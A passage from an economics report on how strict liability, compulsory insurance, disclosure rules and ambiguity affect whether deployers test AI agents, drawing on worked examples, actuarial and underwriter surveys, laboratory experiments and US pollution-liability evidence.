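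A flat premium can still stop harmful deployments. If the chance of a fault were 30%, expected harm would be $3.35 million, more than the agent earns. Without insurance, a retailer that could lose only $2 million would deploy anyway and expect to make $2.05 million. If it had to pay a $3.35 million premium, it would give up the agent. So compulsory insurance can make deployers give up harmful agents even if the insurer knows nothing about the individual deployer, but it encourages testing only if the insurer can use the result.

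Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reached a similar conclusion about care. Someone with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm gains only $100 by reducing the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. With $500,000 of compulsory cover and an insurer that can observe care, the same reduction lowers the premium by $500. If the insurer cannot observe care, the premium does not fall, and the cover weakens the person's existing incentive to take care. The premium itself weakens that incentive slightly more, because someone who spends $10,000 on insurance has only $90,000 left to lose.

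For this reason Shavell found that compulsory insurance can be worse than requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. An asset requirement keeps out the firms with the fewest assets without changing other firms' incentives. But it can also keep out firms that ought to take part. The retailer with $2 million would fail a $10 million requirement, although its untested agent does $0.6 million more good than harm on average. It might also fail an insurance requirement if the premium were due before the agent earned anything. Shavell concluded that the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm a firm might cause, and that the best insurance requirement may be too.

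The case for compulsory AI insurance therefore depends heavily on whether insurers can check the tests. A fire insurer can see a sprinkler system, but an AI insurer would need to know what the deployer asked its agent, how the deployer scored the answers, and whether the developer had changed the model since the tests.

If insurance is optional and insurers still charge $2.4 million, a retailer that can pay its damages would test secretly, buy the policy if the agent were faulty, and go without cover if it were sound. Secret testing would gain the retailer $1.52 million on average and cost the insurer the same amount, while preventing no harm. Insurers could not keep offering such a policy. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report from their earlier work on negligence that information is valuable to a firm when insurers can't tell which firms have it, but this example shows that the reason may have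 nothing to do with safety.

### The risk of a bad classification

So far the retailer has been risk-neutral, caring only about average outcomes. A risk-averse firm may avoid a test because its premium would depend on the result (classification risk), especially when the firm can do little with what it learns.

Suppose the retailer has $20 million in assets and will deploy the agent whatever happens, because it has promised it to customers. The only safeguard costs $1 million and cuts the harm from a faulty agent from $10 million to $8.5 million. If the retailer doesn't test, it buys full cover for $2.4 million. If it tests, it pays $0.5 million for cover when the agent is sound, and a total of $9.5 million for cover and the safeguard when the agent is faulty.

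Testing lowers the average cost by $0.1 million, to $2.3 million, but exposes the retailer to a gamble between a small bill and a very large one. Under logarithmic utility, a common way to represent moderate risk aversion, that gamble is as bad as a certain loss of about $0.39 million. Even a free test would therefore leave the retailer about $0.29 million worse off.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle prove that, under strict liability, a firm can have reason to avoid testing only if insurance is available. An uninsured firm will learn whether its product is dangerous when the damages arrive, so it gains nothing by remaining ignorant and may gain by testing and adjusting its care. An insured firm can share the risk that its product is dangerous with others, but only while nobody knows which firms are dangerous. Because victims receive full compensation in this model, a firm that declines to test for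 this reason is making the right choice for society as well as for itself. This would not hold if the firm could leave victims unpaid.

*Why People Buy Liability Insurance Under the Rule of Simple Negligence* (Crocker and Doherty, 2000) models a firm that faces liability for negligence. The firm can learn its risk and take the required care, which frees it from liability, or it can stay uninformed and buy insurance. A risk-averse firm may prefer to stay uninformed and insured because insurance also protects it against discovering that the required care is expensive. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that a firm that cares only about average costs would not buy the insurance.

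Insurers can remove the problem by fixing the premium before anyone tests. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's solution, every firm pays the same premium, and those that discover a danger receive a rebate for the extra care it requires. The retailer would pay $2.3 million at the start and, if it found a fault and installed the safeguard, get $1 million back to cover it. Its total cost would be $2.3 million either way, $0.1 million less than if it didn't test. An AI insurer could try something similar by promising not to raise the premium after a bad test and paying part of the repair bill. The promise would have to cover renewals, because liability policies commonly renew every year and a deployer that expects a much higher premium next year still has a reason not to test.

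### When no insurer will cover the risk

Compulsory insurance cannot solve the problem of limited assets if insurers refuse to cover the harm. Weil, who wrote *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* with Pistillo and colleagues, has proposed punitive damages for such cases. When an AI system causes an accident that its owner can pay for, the court would also charge the owner for the uninsurable disaster that the same conduct might have caused.

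Suppose a company has $50 million, and its AI system has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million disaster and a 20% chance of causing a small accident that reveals the same weakness. The company would be unable to pay $450 million of the damages from the disaster, which is an expected shortfall of $4.5 million. Adding $22.5 million to the damages for the small accident would raise the company's expected payments by the same $4.5 million, giving it a reason to look for the weakness before either accident happened.

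The proposal works only if disasters have the same cause as smaller, more common accidents and the company can pay the extra charge. The retailer with only $2 million to lose could not pay $22.5 million, so the threat would hardly affect it. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, which insurers could not do. If the court set the chance at 0.1% instead of 1%, the charge would fall to $2.25 million.

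### When other people learn the result

A test result may affect customers' decisions as well as the firm's. Polinsky and Shavell ask whether the law should make firms disclose what they learn about their products. A duty to disclose helps customers if the firm has information, but it can also discourage the firm from acquiring it.

Suppose the retailer has no liability and customers bear all the harm. They would pay a total of $3 million for the agent's services, minus the harm they expect. If the retailer must disclose its test results, it can earn $2.5 million from an agent that passes and nothing from one that fails. It earns $0.6 million from an untested agent. The test is worth $1.4 million to the retailer, the same as under full strict liability.

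If disclosure is voluntary, the retailer can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Customers know this, so they are suspicious of retailers that publish nothing. Say a quarter of such retailers have tested their agents. Among those that publish nothing, one in four agents will be faulty rather than one in five, and customers will pay only $125,000 in total. A retailer that tests then has an 80% chance of raising its earnings from $125,000 to $2.5 million, so the test is worth $1.9 million. The retailer would therefore buy a $1.6 million test that it would refuse if it had to disclose the result.

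Firms have more reason to test if they can hide the results. A firm that tests can still sell a bad product, and one that doesn't test earns less because customers suspect it of hiding something. Polinsky and Shavell find that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure may be better for society. Under voluntary disclosure, firms test more and customers learn of more good results, but firms can also sell products they know to be dangerous. They reach the same result under negligence, because a firm that takes the required care pays no damages and customers still bear the harm.

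Under strict liability, by contrast, the duty to disclose does not change the incentive to test. Customers expect full compensation for any harm, so the test result does not affect what they will pay. The retailer wants the result only to work out its own costs, and the test is worth $1.4 million to the retailer whether or not it must publish the result.

This depends on customers receiving the compensation. If the retailer can lose only $2 million, customers who know that may care a great deal about the test result, because they would bear $8 million of the harm from a faulty agent. They would refuse to pay for an agent that failed a published test, which would restore the incentive that the retailer's limited assets had removed. Strangers whom the agent might injure would not exert the same pressure, because they buy nothing from the retailer.

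Customers may also want to know the risk so they can protect themselves. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a strictly liable firm has a reason to disclose even bad news, because a warning reduces the harm the firm must pay for. This holds provided that customers lose their claim if they fail to take reasonable precautions. A retailer that knows its agent gives poor advice about gas appliances could tell customers to check the manual. The warning would help the retailer and its customers, but it would also show that the retailer knew about the problem.

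### A bad result on file

Testing can lose a firm money if it is too late to act on the result, because the test creates a record of what the firm knew. Suppose the retailer has already deployed its agent and cannot undo the consequences. If the agent is faulty and a bad test result is on file, a court will add $4 million in punitive damages. Testing prevents no harm and has a 20% chance of costing the retailer $4 million, an average loss of $0.8 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle, following an argument by Kaplow, stress that information is useful only if the firm gets it before making its decisions.

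In most AI deployments, a firm can act on a test result because it can usually switch the agent off. If the retailer tests halfway through the agent's life and stops using a faulty one, it gives up $1.5 million in earnings and avoids $5 million in damages. With a 20% chance of a fault, the test has an expected value of $0.7 million. If the court adds the $4 million merely because the bad result exists, testing instead leaves the retailer with an expected loss of $0.1 million. The retailer keeps the $0.7 million gain if the court punishes only firms that continue using an agent after a bad result.

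The same threat does not deter testing before launch. A retailer that tests first and abandons a faulty agent never faces the punitive damages, because the agent never harms anyone. But the threat could deter a bank from checking an AI system's past lending decisions. Switching the system off would protect future applicants but not reverse past refusals, and a test might supply evidence for thousands of old claims.

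### Firms that do not believe in the danger

All these calculations use the firm's own estimate of the risk. A retailer that puts the chance of a fault at 2% will refuse a $500,000 test, even if the true chance is 20% and the test is worth $1.4 million. Damages for a faulty agent would have to rise from $10 million to $28 million before the retailer would pay for the test. A regulator could not work out that figure without knowing the retailer's estimate.

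Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles examined this problem for AI developers in a May 2026 model. There, charging developers for harm fails because their beliefs are private, but requiring a trial works. The same difficulty arises with deployers. Liability affects a confident firm only to the extent that it expects to pay, whereas a trial requirement applies even if the firm believes its product is safe.

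*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more favourable to liability. In its model, liability raises spending on verification, which means checking what AI systems produce. The retailer example fits both findings. Full liability makes the test worth $1.4 million to a retailer that estimates the risk correctly and can pay, but only $140,000 to an overconfident one.

A required trial would correct for overconfidence, but not for limited assets. The retailer with $2 million to lose would run the trial, learn that its agent was faulty and deploy it anyway for a profit of $1 million. To prevent that, the regulator would also need the power to stop the launch.

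## Experiments on how insurers and liable parties respond to ambiguity

In the models, an unknown probability could raise a premium or change how much care a firm takes, but the size of the effect depends on how people respond to ambiguity. Researchers have studied this by asking insurance professionals to price invented risks, including computer warranties, earthquakes, leaking tanks and urns of coloured balls. They have also paid students to act as firms that must compensate their victims. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on AI liability.

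### Actuaries pricing a warranty

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) asked people with a good grasp of economics, including professional actuaries, to price insurance both as consumers and as insurers. When a loss was unlikely, people in both roles put a higher price on cover if the probability of the loss was ambiguous. This aversion to ambiguity weakened as losses became more likely, and consumers facing a very likely loss preferred ambiguity. People in the insurer's role were more averse to ambiguity than people in the consumer's role.

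Serious harm from a deployed AI system is usually an unlikely loss, so a deployer and its insurer should both dislike not knowing the odds, but the insurer may dislike it more. If the insurer wants an extra $300 because the odds are unknown and the deployer would pay only an extra $200, they may fail to agree on a policy that both would have accepted if the odds were known.

A second study, *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992), measured actuaries' loadings in more detail. Its questionnaire went to 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society in North America, and about 40% replied. Respondents had an average of 14 years' experience. Each advised an imaginary computer maker on the price of a one-year warranty for a component that would cost $100 to repair.

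In some versions, experts had tested the component and agreed on its chance of failure. In others, they disagreed about the test results, and the actuary received the same figure as a best estimate, with a warning to have no confidence in it. The figure was 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Failures were either independent or perfectly correlated, meaning that if one component failed, they all did. The correlated version resembles a hidden fault in an AI model that many deployers share.

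Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, give the median answers for a production run of 100,000 computers. They imply these prices per computer:

| Chance of failure | Expected loss | Independent, known | Independent, ambiguous | Correlated, known | Correlated, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
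| 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

When a correlated failure had a 1% chance, the actuaries' median price was nine times as high if that probability was ambiguous. That price would equal the expected loss only if the component failed 11% of the time. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, so the exact multiples are unreliable, but the pattern holds across the whole survey. The expected loss averaged 85% of the price for known, independent failures, 56% when the probability was ambiguous, 60% when failures were correlated, and 36% when both applied.

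The loading was also proportionally larger for rarer losses. With 10,000 computers and independent failures, ambiguity reduced the expected loss's share of the price from 79% to 41% when the chance of failure was 0.1%, and from 93% to 73% when it was 10%.

The actuaries charged much more to insure correlated failures when the probability was ambiguous, which is hard to explain with standard theory. An insurer that covers perfectly correlated failures has in effect made one large bet. If it maximizes expected utility, it should use its average estimate of the probability, and disagreement among the experts should add nothing to the price. Six actuaries refused to insure at all, and five of them had received the version with correlated failures and an ambiguous probability.

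Seventy actuaries wrote notes explaining their answers. Twenty charged only the expected loss. Thirty calculated it and quoted a higher price without saying how they reached that price. Fifteen multiplied the expected loss by a safety factor, and five added an amount based on how much losses might vary. One actuary, pricing a loss with an ambiguous 35% probability, added 25% and labelled it "Conf factor", presumably for confidence, but added nothing when the probability was known.

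These rules of thumb matter to a deployer that hopes testing will reduce its premium. An insurer that adds a flat 25% whenever a risk feels unfamiliar may still charge the full 25% after a test halves the range of possible probabilities.

The actuaries did not have to sell anything at these prices, and a real insurer might cut its price to win a customer. But competition can also justify a loading. Hogarth and Kunreuther cite an argument that when insurers' estimates differ, the insurer with the lowest one will charge the least and win the business, often because its estimate was too low. An AI insurer that believes an overly favourable test report could lose money this way, so a loading may be sensible even for an insurer that doesn't mind ambiguity.

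### Underwriters, reinsurers and the fear of insolvency

Actuaries recommend a price, but underwriters decide whether to offer a policy and what to charge. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros report a survey of underwriters at 190 randomly chosen insurance companies. *Ambiguity and underwriter decision processes* (Kunreuther, Meszaros and colleagues, 1995) describes the survey more fully. Underwriters at 43 companies returned 171 questionnaires, a response rate of 19%.

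The underwriters priced a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. In the ambiguous versions, experts disagreed widely about the 1%. In the versions with an uncertain loss, $1 million was only the best estimate, and the loss could be anything from nothing to $2 million. The expected loss was $10,000 every time. The average answers imply these premiums:

| Risk | Both known | Ambiguous probability | Uncertain loss | Both unknown |
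|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed danger | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake damage to a factory | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Liability for a leaking underground tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

The tank case is the closest of the three to AI, because the policy covers the owner's liability and few insurers had experience of such claims. Ambiguity about the probability raised the premium by 54%, and adding uncertainty about the loss brought the increase to 85%. Even when both the probability and the loss were known, underwriters charged far more than the expected loss, although the instructions told them to leave out expenses and profit. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that the underwriters were thinking of the other policies their companies had already sold.

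Premiums may also be inflated because an underwriter may add a loading without realizing that the actuary has already added one. If each adds 25%, the premium rises by 56%. Kunreuther and colleagues recommend that actuaries tell underwriters about their adjustments.

Kunreuther and colleagues attribute much of the extra charge to fear of insolvency, which is also the basis of Dietz and Walker's premium formula. Managers also have personal reasons for caution, because a failed company can ruin their careers, while its owners can spread their investments across many companies.

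Some of the actuaries' comments support this explanation. Several complained that the warranty questionnaire omitted how much the company could afford to lose. Another actuary, discussing a correlated failure with an ambiguous 10% probability, worried about ruin and the reaction of directors, stockholders, regulators and the trade press. This actuary would either refuse the risk or want a premium "near 100 cents to the dollar".

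The prices give less support to the idea that insurers fear insolvency. Increasing the number of computers from 10,000 to 100,000 raised the worst possible loss from $1 million to $10 million, but had no statistically significant effect on the price per computer. An insurer with little capital to spare should have charged more per computer. The actuaries may have imagined a company that could easily absorb a $10 million loss. None of the surveys varied the insurer's capital, so their results do not distinguish fear of insolvency from dislike of unknown odds.

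Many insurers also depend on reinsurers, which cover them against very large losses. Kunreuther and colleagues sent 1,390 questionnaires to underwriters of reinsurance and other specialist cover, but received only 123 valid answers. For a defective batch of products with a 0.5% chance of a loss, the average answers imply a premium of about $8,500 per $1 million of cover when underwriters knew both the probability and the size of the loss. The premium rose to $14,300 when the probability was ambiguous and $16,900 when the size of the loss was also uncertain.

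Because so few reinsurers replied, the researchers also interviewed some of them. Preliminary results suggest that the reason for the ambiguity affects whether reinsurers offer cover at all. Reinsurers said they would probably still offer a policy, perhaps at a higher price, if experts disagreed about the probability or the risk was unfamiliar. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they were missing something important or could not tell how good their information was. In those cases they feared the client knew more than they did.

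By this reasoning, a deployer with little evidence about its AI agent might still get insurance if the insurer believed nobody else knew more about the agent. A polished test report might even hurt the deployer's chances if the insurer could not tell who chose the test questions or whether the deployer had left out earlier failures.

### When two experts disagree

An AI deployer may receive conflicting evidence about a system, such as a benchmark suggesting that dangerous answers are very rare and a red team finding several in an afternoon. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) tested whether insurers treat this kind of conflict differently from an imprecise estimate that the sources agree on.

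In an online experiment, 80 American insurance professionals, nearly two-thirds of them actuaries, imagined working for a company that insured 1,000 homes. They set premiums for floods, hurricanes and house fires that would each cost $100,000 per damaged home. Two risk-modelling firms advised them on the yearly chance of damage. In one version, both firms estimated it at 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, which Cabantous and colleagues call imprecise ambiguity. In the third, called conflict ambiguity, one firm estimated it at 0.5% and the other at 2%.

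On average, premiums for one year of cover were 25% higher with the shared range than with the agreed 1%, and 30% higher with the conflicting estimates. Ambiguity aversion may not explain all of this increase, because an insurer that simply averaged 0.5% and 2% would get 1.25% and also charge 25% more.

Cabantous and colleagues repeated their comparison after subtracting the average expected loss, and premiums were still significantly higher under ambiguity. However, their manuscript gives that average as $1,125 instead of the correct $1,250, so the check overstates the remaining loading by $125. The median premiums are better evidence of ambiguity aversion, because they rose by 50% to 92.5%.

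There is only weak evidence that insurers charge more when risk estimates conflict than when they share an imprecise range. Across all three hazards, one-year premiums were 4.5% higher with conflicting estimates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Premiums were 8.5% higher for floods and 13.9% higher for hurricanes, but neither difference was statistically significant. For house fires, they were 8.3% lower, a difference that was barely significant.

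Conflict made the insurers doubt their advisers, at least about fires. When the two firms agreed on 1%, 58% of participants thought both had done their work very well. When the firms contradicted each other, only 20% thought so, and 44% thought at least one had not done its work well. Yet fire was the only hazard for which conflict lowered the premium. Insurers have long records of house fires, so perhaps they trusted their own knowledge over the advisers'. An insurer covering AI has no such records and may have to rely more on whatever tests it receives.

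A second test might raise a deployer's premium. Suppose an insurer charges $10,000 when two evaluators agree on a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, and its premium is proportional to the agreed estimate. A deployer whose only test suggests a 0.5% chance pays $5,000. A second evaluator then puts the chance at 2%. If the insurer adds 30% to the 1% premium, as participants did on average, the deployer pays $13,000.

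Most of that $8,000 increase comes from the bad news in the second test. An insurer that averaged the estimates would charge $12,500, so only $500 is due to the insurer's dislike of conflicting estimates. In the opposite order, the second test would have lowered the premium from $20,000 to $13,000. A deployer therefore has a reason to stop testing after a good first result and to pay for another test after a bad one. Cabantous and colleagues always gave insurers two estimates, so they did not measure how insurers respond when a second one arrives.

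### Evidence about a single client

None of these studies tests whether new evidence about one client lowers that client's premium. In the surveys, the ambiguity was a fixed part of the scenario that clients could not reduce. Kunreuther and colleagues recommend inspections of underground tanks, which they expect to make insurers more confident in their estimates, but the underwriters they surveyed never saw an inspection report.

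Their figures suggest how much such a report might be worth. At the time, testing a tank cost about $1,000. In the underwriter survey, the premium was $9,500 lower for a tank with a known 1% chance of a $1 million loss than for one with an ambiguous 1% chance. If a test could remove that ambiguity, it would pay for itself many times over in a single year.

A real test could also show that the tank was corroded and raise the estimate well above 1%. The survey compares two hypothetical tanks with the same best estimate, so it leaves out this risk. It also assumes that the underwriter believes the evidence.

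In a more useful experiment, underwriters would quote a premium for a deployer's application, then quote again after seeing a test report. Researchers could vary the test result, who paid for the test, and whether the developer had updated the model since. Trout and colleagues' proposal to base AI premiums on evaluations depends on how the report would change the quote. The older surveys suggest only that there is a large ambiguity loading that test results might reduce.

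### People who must pay for the harm

In other experiments, participants played the firm that causes the harm. Pannequin and Ropaul compared strict liability with negligence in a 2015 laboratory experiment near Paris (*Self-Insurance And Liability Insurance Under Ambiguity*). Their 122 participants were 22 years old on average, and most studied economics or management.

In each round, a participant started with 10,000 units of play money, worth €10, and ran an activity that might damage the environment. An accident would cost 10,000 units if the participant had taken no precautions. Spending 400 units on precautions cut the damage to 4,200, and spending the maximum of 1,000 cut it to 1,800. The chance of an accident was 10% in some rounds. In others it was 0%, 10% or 20%, depending on the unknown colours of two balls in an urn. Participants could not look inside the urn first, so they had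 no equivalent of testing.

Under strict liability, participants paid for all the damage. Under negligence, they paid nothing if they had spent at least 400 units on precautions, the amount Pannequin and Ropaul treated as best for society. In half the rounds, participants could also buy insurance. Its price was the expected loss at a 10% chance of damage, even when the true chance was ambiguous. The table shows the share of decisions in which participants spent less than, exactly, or more than 400 units.

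| Liability rule | Chance of accident | Insurance available | Less than 400 | Exactly 400 | More than 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Known | No | 37% | 12% | 51% |
| Strict liability | Ambiguous | No | 26% | 10% | 64% |
| Strict liability | Known | Yes | 55% | 17% | 28% |
| Strict liability | Ambiguous | Yes | 49% | 22% | 29% |
| Negligence | Known | No | 23% | 74% | 4% |
| Negligence | Ambiguous | No | 20% | 76% | 4% |
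| Negligence | Known | Yes | 28% | 70% | 2% |
| Negligence | Ambiguous | Yes | 26% | 69% | 4% |

Without insurance, ambiguity made strictly liable participants more cautious, and the share who spent more than 400 units on precautions rose from 51% to 64%. Insurance had a larger effect in the other direction, lowering their average spending from above 400 units to below it. Under negligence, neither ambiguity nor insurance had much effect, which is what Teitelbaum, and Chakravarty and Kelsey, would expect.

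The payoffs, however, made negligence look better than it might in practice. Under strict liability, spending 300 or 400 units led to the same expected total cost of 820. Spending 500 raised that cost by only 20 units, or two euro cents. Strictly liable participants therefore had almost no financial reason to choose exactly 400. Under negligence, spending 300 instead of 400 raised the expected cost from 400 units to 820. Participants also knew the exact threshold, which deployers usually do not.

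Participants bought insurance mostly when they were strictly liable, but ambiguity did not affect their purchases as the model predicted. Participants classified as ambiguity-averse in an earlier task did not buy significantly more insurance when the odds were unknown, while those who liked ambiguity did. When the odds were ambiguous, the ambiguity-averse participants bought insurance in 60% of their decisions under strict liability and 27% under negligence. For those who liked ambiguity, the figures were 79% and 14%. Only ten of the 122 participants were ambiguity-averse, so their results are weak evidence about cautious firms.

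The precautions in this experiment reduced the size of the damage. *Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules* (Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter, 2016) instead studied precautions that make accidents rarer, as testing and repairs mostly do. The participants were 160 students at the University of Strasbourg, all strictly liable.

Each student had 80 units for the round and could spend up to 80 on prevention. An accident cost the victim 90 units. Students with unlimited liability repaid the full 90, if necessary from a separate payment of 100 units for taking part. Those with limited liability paid only what remained of their 80 units. Average spending on prevention was:

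| Liability | Known probability | Ambiguous probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 23.4 | 28.9 |
| Limited | 33.0 | 28.5 |

Ambiguity raised spending by 23% among students who had to pay for all the harm and lowered it by 14% among those with limited liability. The increase is encouraging for supporters of full liability, because the students who were fully liable could also afford to pay. The students with limited liability resemble judgment-proof firms.

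When the odds were known, however, students with limited liability spent more than those with unlimited liability, which seems to contradict Shavell's account of firms that cannot pay. A student with limited liability lost everything after an accident, and so lost nothing extra by having spent money on prevention. The victim bore that cost by receiving less compensation. This matters when accidents are common, and in this experiment the chance of one was 87% with no prevention and 38% after a student spent 40 units. If a deployer had a 1% chance of an accident, victims would bear only about 1% of the cost of prevention in this way.

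Lampach and colleagues also gave students who faced ambiguous odds a simulator that showed what each level of spending would achieve under every possible set of odds. A deployer that pays for red teaming usually has no such tool.

Bajtelsmit, Coats and Thistle (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices*, found that ambiguity had the opposite effect when participants could not buy insurance. They invested less in precaution if the probability of a loss was ambiguous than if they knew it. When participants could buy insurance, they became more likely to do so as the ambiguous probability of a loss increased. Bajtelsmit and colleagues suggest this may explain why people tend to overinsure against liability instead of taking enough care to meet the legal standard.

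The laboratory evidence is mixed on how a deployer would act if its insurer has excluded AI from coverage. The French experiments suggest that unknown odds would lead it to take more care, provided it can pay for the harm, while Bajtelsmit and colleagues' results suggest that it would take less.

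## Pollution liability: evidence on precaution, insurance and insolvency

Pollution liability provides evidence of how businesses respond over several years, which experiments with students spending play money cannot. American firms have faced large bills for leaks, spills and buried waste since the 1980s. Some changes in the law affected certain firms but not similar ones elsewhere, so economists could compare them. Most of these firms had a fair idea of what could go wrong, so the studies provide more evidence on who pays and how insurers set prices than on ambiguity itself.

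### The Superfund law and the insurers' retreat

Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), often called the Superfund law, in 1980, after chemicals seeped out of an old industrial dump at Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York. Under the law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up a contaminated site and bill the companies responsible, or order them to do the work. Liability is strict and retroactive, so even a careful company can owe money for waste it dumped legally decades before 1980. Liability is also usually joint and several, so the government can collect the whole cost from any one of the companies and leave it to pursue the others for their shares.

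*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) reports that liability averages $43 million for each site on the EPA's priority list, and that claims name nearly a dozen parties on average. A company that produced a twelfth of the waste at an average site might therefore have to pay the full $43 million if the other eleven were bankrupt. The EPA also claimed $4.8 billion, $3.6 billion and $2.1 billion from three large companies, but all three filed for bankruptcy and it recovered only a fraction of the money.

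Insurers began limiting pollution coverage before 1980. The general liability policies of the 1960s were broad enough to cover many slow leaks. In the early 1970s insurers added a clause that excluded pollution unless the release was "sudden and accidental". Some courts read "sudden" as abrupt, and others as unexpected, which could include a leak from a drum that had been rusting for 20 years. A few insurers sold separate policies for gradual pollution, but most of them stopped in the mid-1980s. In 1986 the industry replaced the disputed clause in its standard policy with the absolute pollution exclusion, which excluded nearly all pollution claims.

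CERCLA liability was unusually hard to insure. An insurer that sold a policy in 1965 could not have charged for a liability that Congress created 15 years later, and joint and several liability made the cost of insuring one company depend on the solvency of the others liable for the same site. Insurers whose policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI run a similar risk of paying for losses they never priced.

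Specialist pollution insurance became easier to buy in the 1990s, and insurers priced it by site. The best record of this pricing comes from insurance for fuel tanks. Firms' ability to pay damages also matters, and several studies examined it separately.

### Strict liability and small firms

Many states passed their own versions of the Superfund law, but only some imposed strict liability. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) used this difference to study accidental releases of toxic chemicals. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. But in states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases.

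A 2001 version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* found that strict liability reduced releases only in a model that allowed for the possibility that states might have adopted it because they had many spills. Without this correction, the law could look as though it caused spills. The correction is sensible, but it means a simple comparison of states would not show the benefit. The data were also state totals from 1987 to 1995, so they cannot show what any single firm did.

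The effect also differed between chemicals. Alberini and Austin, in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, found that strict liability did not help explain spills of halogenated solvents once they accounted for the number and type of local factories. In states with strict liability, small firms had a disproportionate share of the acid, ammonia and chlorine spills.

One explanation, which Ringleb and Wiggins argued for in 1990, is that dangerous work moves to firms with few assets to lose. Their evidence, as summarised in Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), is that the number of small firms in dangerous American industries grew during the 1970s, just as courts and regulators became more aggressive about hidden hazards such as workplace carcinogens. Boomhower is wary of such comparisons between industries, because small firms may also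 differ from large ones in skill and experience. The 2001 version of Alberini and Austin's study suggests a weaker form of this explanation, in which small firms took on riskier processes but did not necessarily become more numerous.

The AI equivalent would be a bank that hires a contractor with few assets to run its lending agent. If the contractor alone were liable, strict liability would give neither company much reason to test the agent.

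### When a parent company no longer has to pay

A company can also move a hazard into a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. The parent does not normally owe the subsidiary's debts. In the 1980s and 1990s, however, some federal appeals courts held parents liable under CERCLA if they controlled the polluting subsidiary or merely had the power to control it. Other appeals courts required proof that the parent had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. The Supreme Court resolved the disagreement in 1998, holding in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself.

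The ruling changed the position of plants in about half the country and had little effect on plants elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using data from 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent in different regions, and plants that use the same chemicals.

In the five years after the ruling, plants in the affected regions increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% relative to plants elsewhere. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, which makes a regional boom or a change in local attitudes an unlikely explanation. Output and employment hardly changed, but plants made 15–17% fewer waste-reducing modifications to equipment and production processes. They did not cut back on measures such as better record-keeping, which usually cost less.

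As the judgment-proof model predicts, the increase came mainly from subsidiaries that were already less solvent and from parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score also rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Parents may have left less money in their subsidiaries once they no longer had to cover the cleanup, but the extra pollution could also have damaged the subsidiaries' credit.

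The effect is modest, perhaps because other federal laws continued to regulate waste at working plants. It is also an average over entries for each plant and chemical, about 85% of which showed no ground pollution. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a much larger figure, with each extra layer of corporate hierarchy associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions. But companies with dirty plants may add layers to protect themselves, so that figure does not show how much pollution the layers cause.

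These plants knew how much they emitted, because they measured their emissions and reported them to the EPA in pounds. A deployer that put its agent in such a subsidiary could likewise ignore a bad test result.

### Texas drillers and compulsory bonds

Texas made it harder for firms to avoid paying. Oil and gas companies are supposed to seal a well with cement when it stops producing, but some dissolve first and leave an "orphan well" that the state must seal. Between 1983 and 2008, orphan wells caused 17% of the cases of groundwater contamination from oil and gas that Texas detected. Fines had little effect on companies that no longer existed. In 2001 and 2002, the state's regulator imposed $5.2 million in penalties and collected $1.7 million.

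A 2001 law required every operator to post a bond, and starting in March 2002 each had to comply at its next annual licence renewal. Operators could deposit their own money, but 97% of those with bonds bought them from an insurer or a bank, which promised to pay the state if the operator failed to clean up and could then seek repayment from the operator. The required amount was $2 per foot of well depth, or a flat sum of $25,000 to $250,000 for a group of wells. Operators with strong finances typically paid 1–2.5% of that amount each year, while those with weak finances or bad safety records might pay more than 10–15% and have to put up collateral. Boomhower calculates that a bond for five wells of average depth would cost a low-risk operator $330 a year and a high-risk one $2,475.

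Each operator's renewal month depended on when it had first applied for a licence, so operators could not choose when the rule reached them. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the bonds from that of oil prices. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives the estimated share of operators that left the industry each year, counting from March to February:

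| Size of operator | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The bonds drove out some small operators and had almost no effect on large ones. The operators that left were more likely to have poor environmental records. Many of their wells stayed in production under new owners. Among the smallest three-fifths of operators, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.0% in the years around it. Small operators that remained in business cut their output by about 5%.

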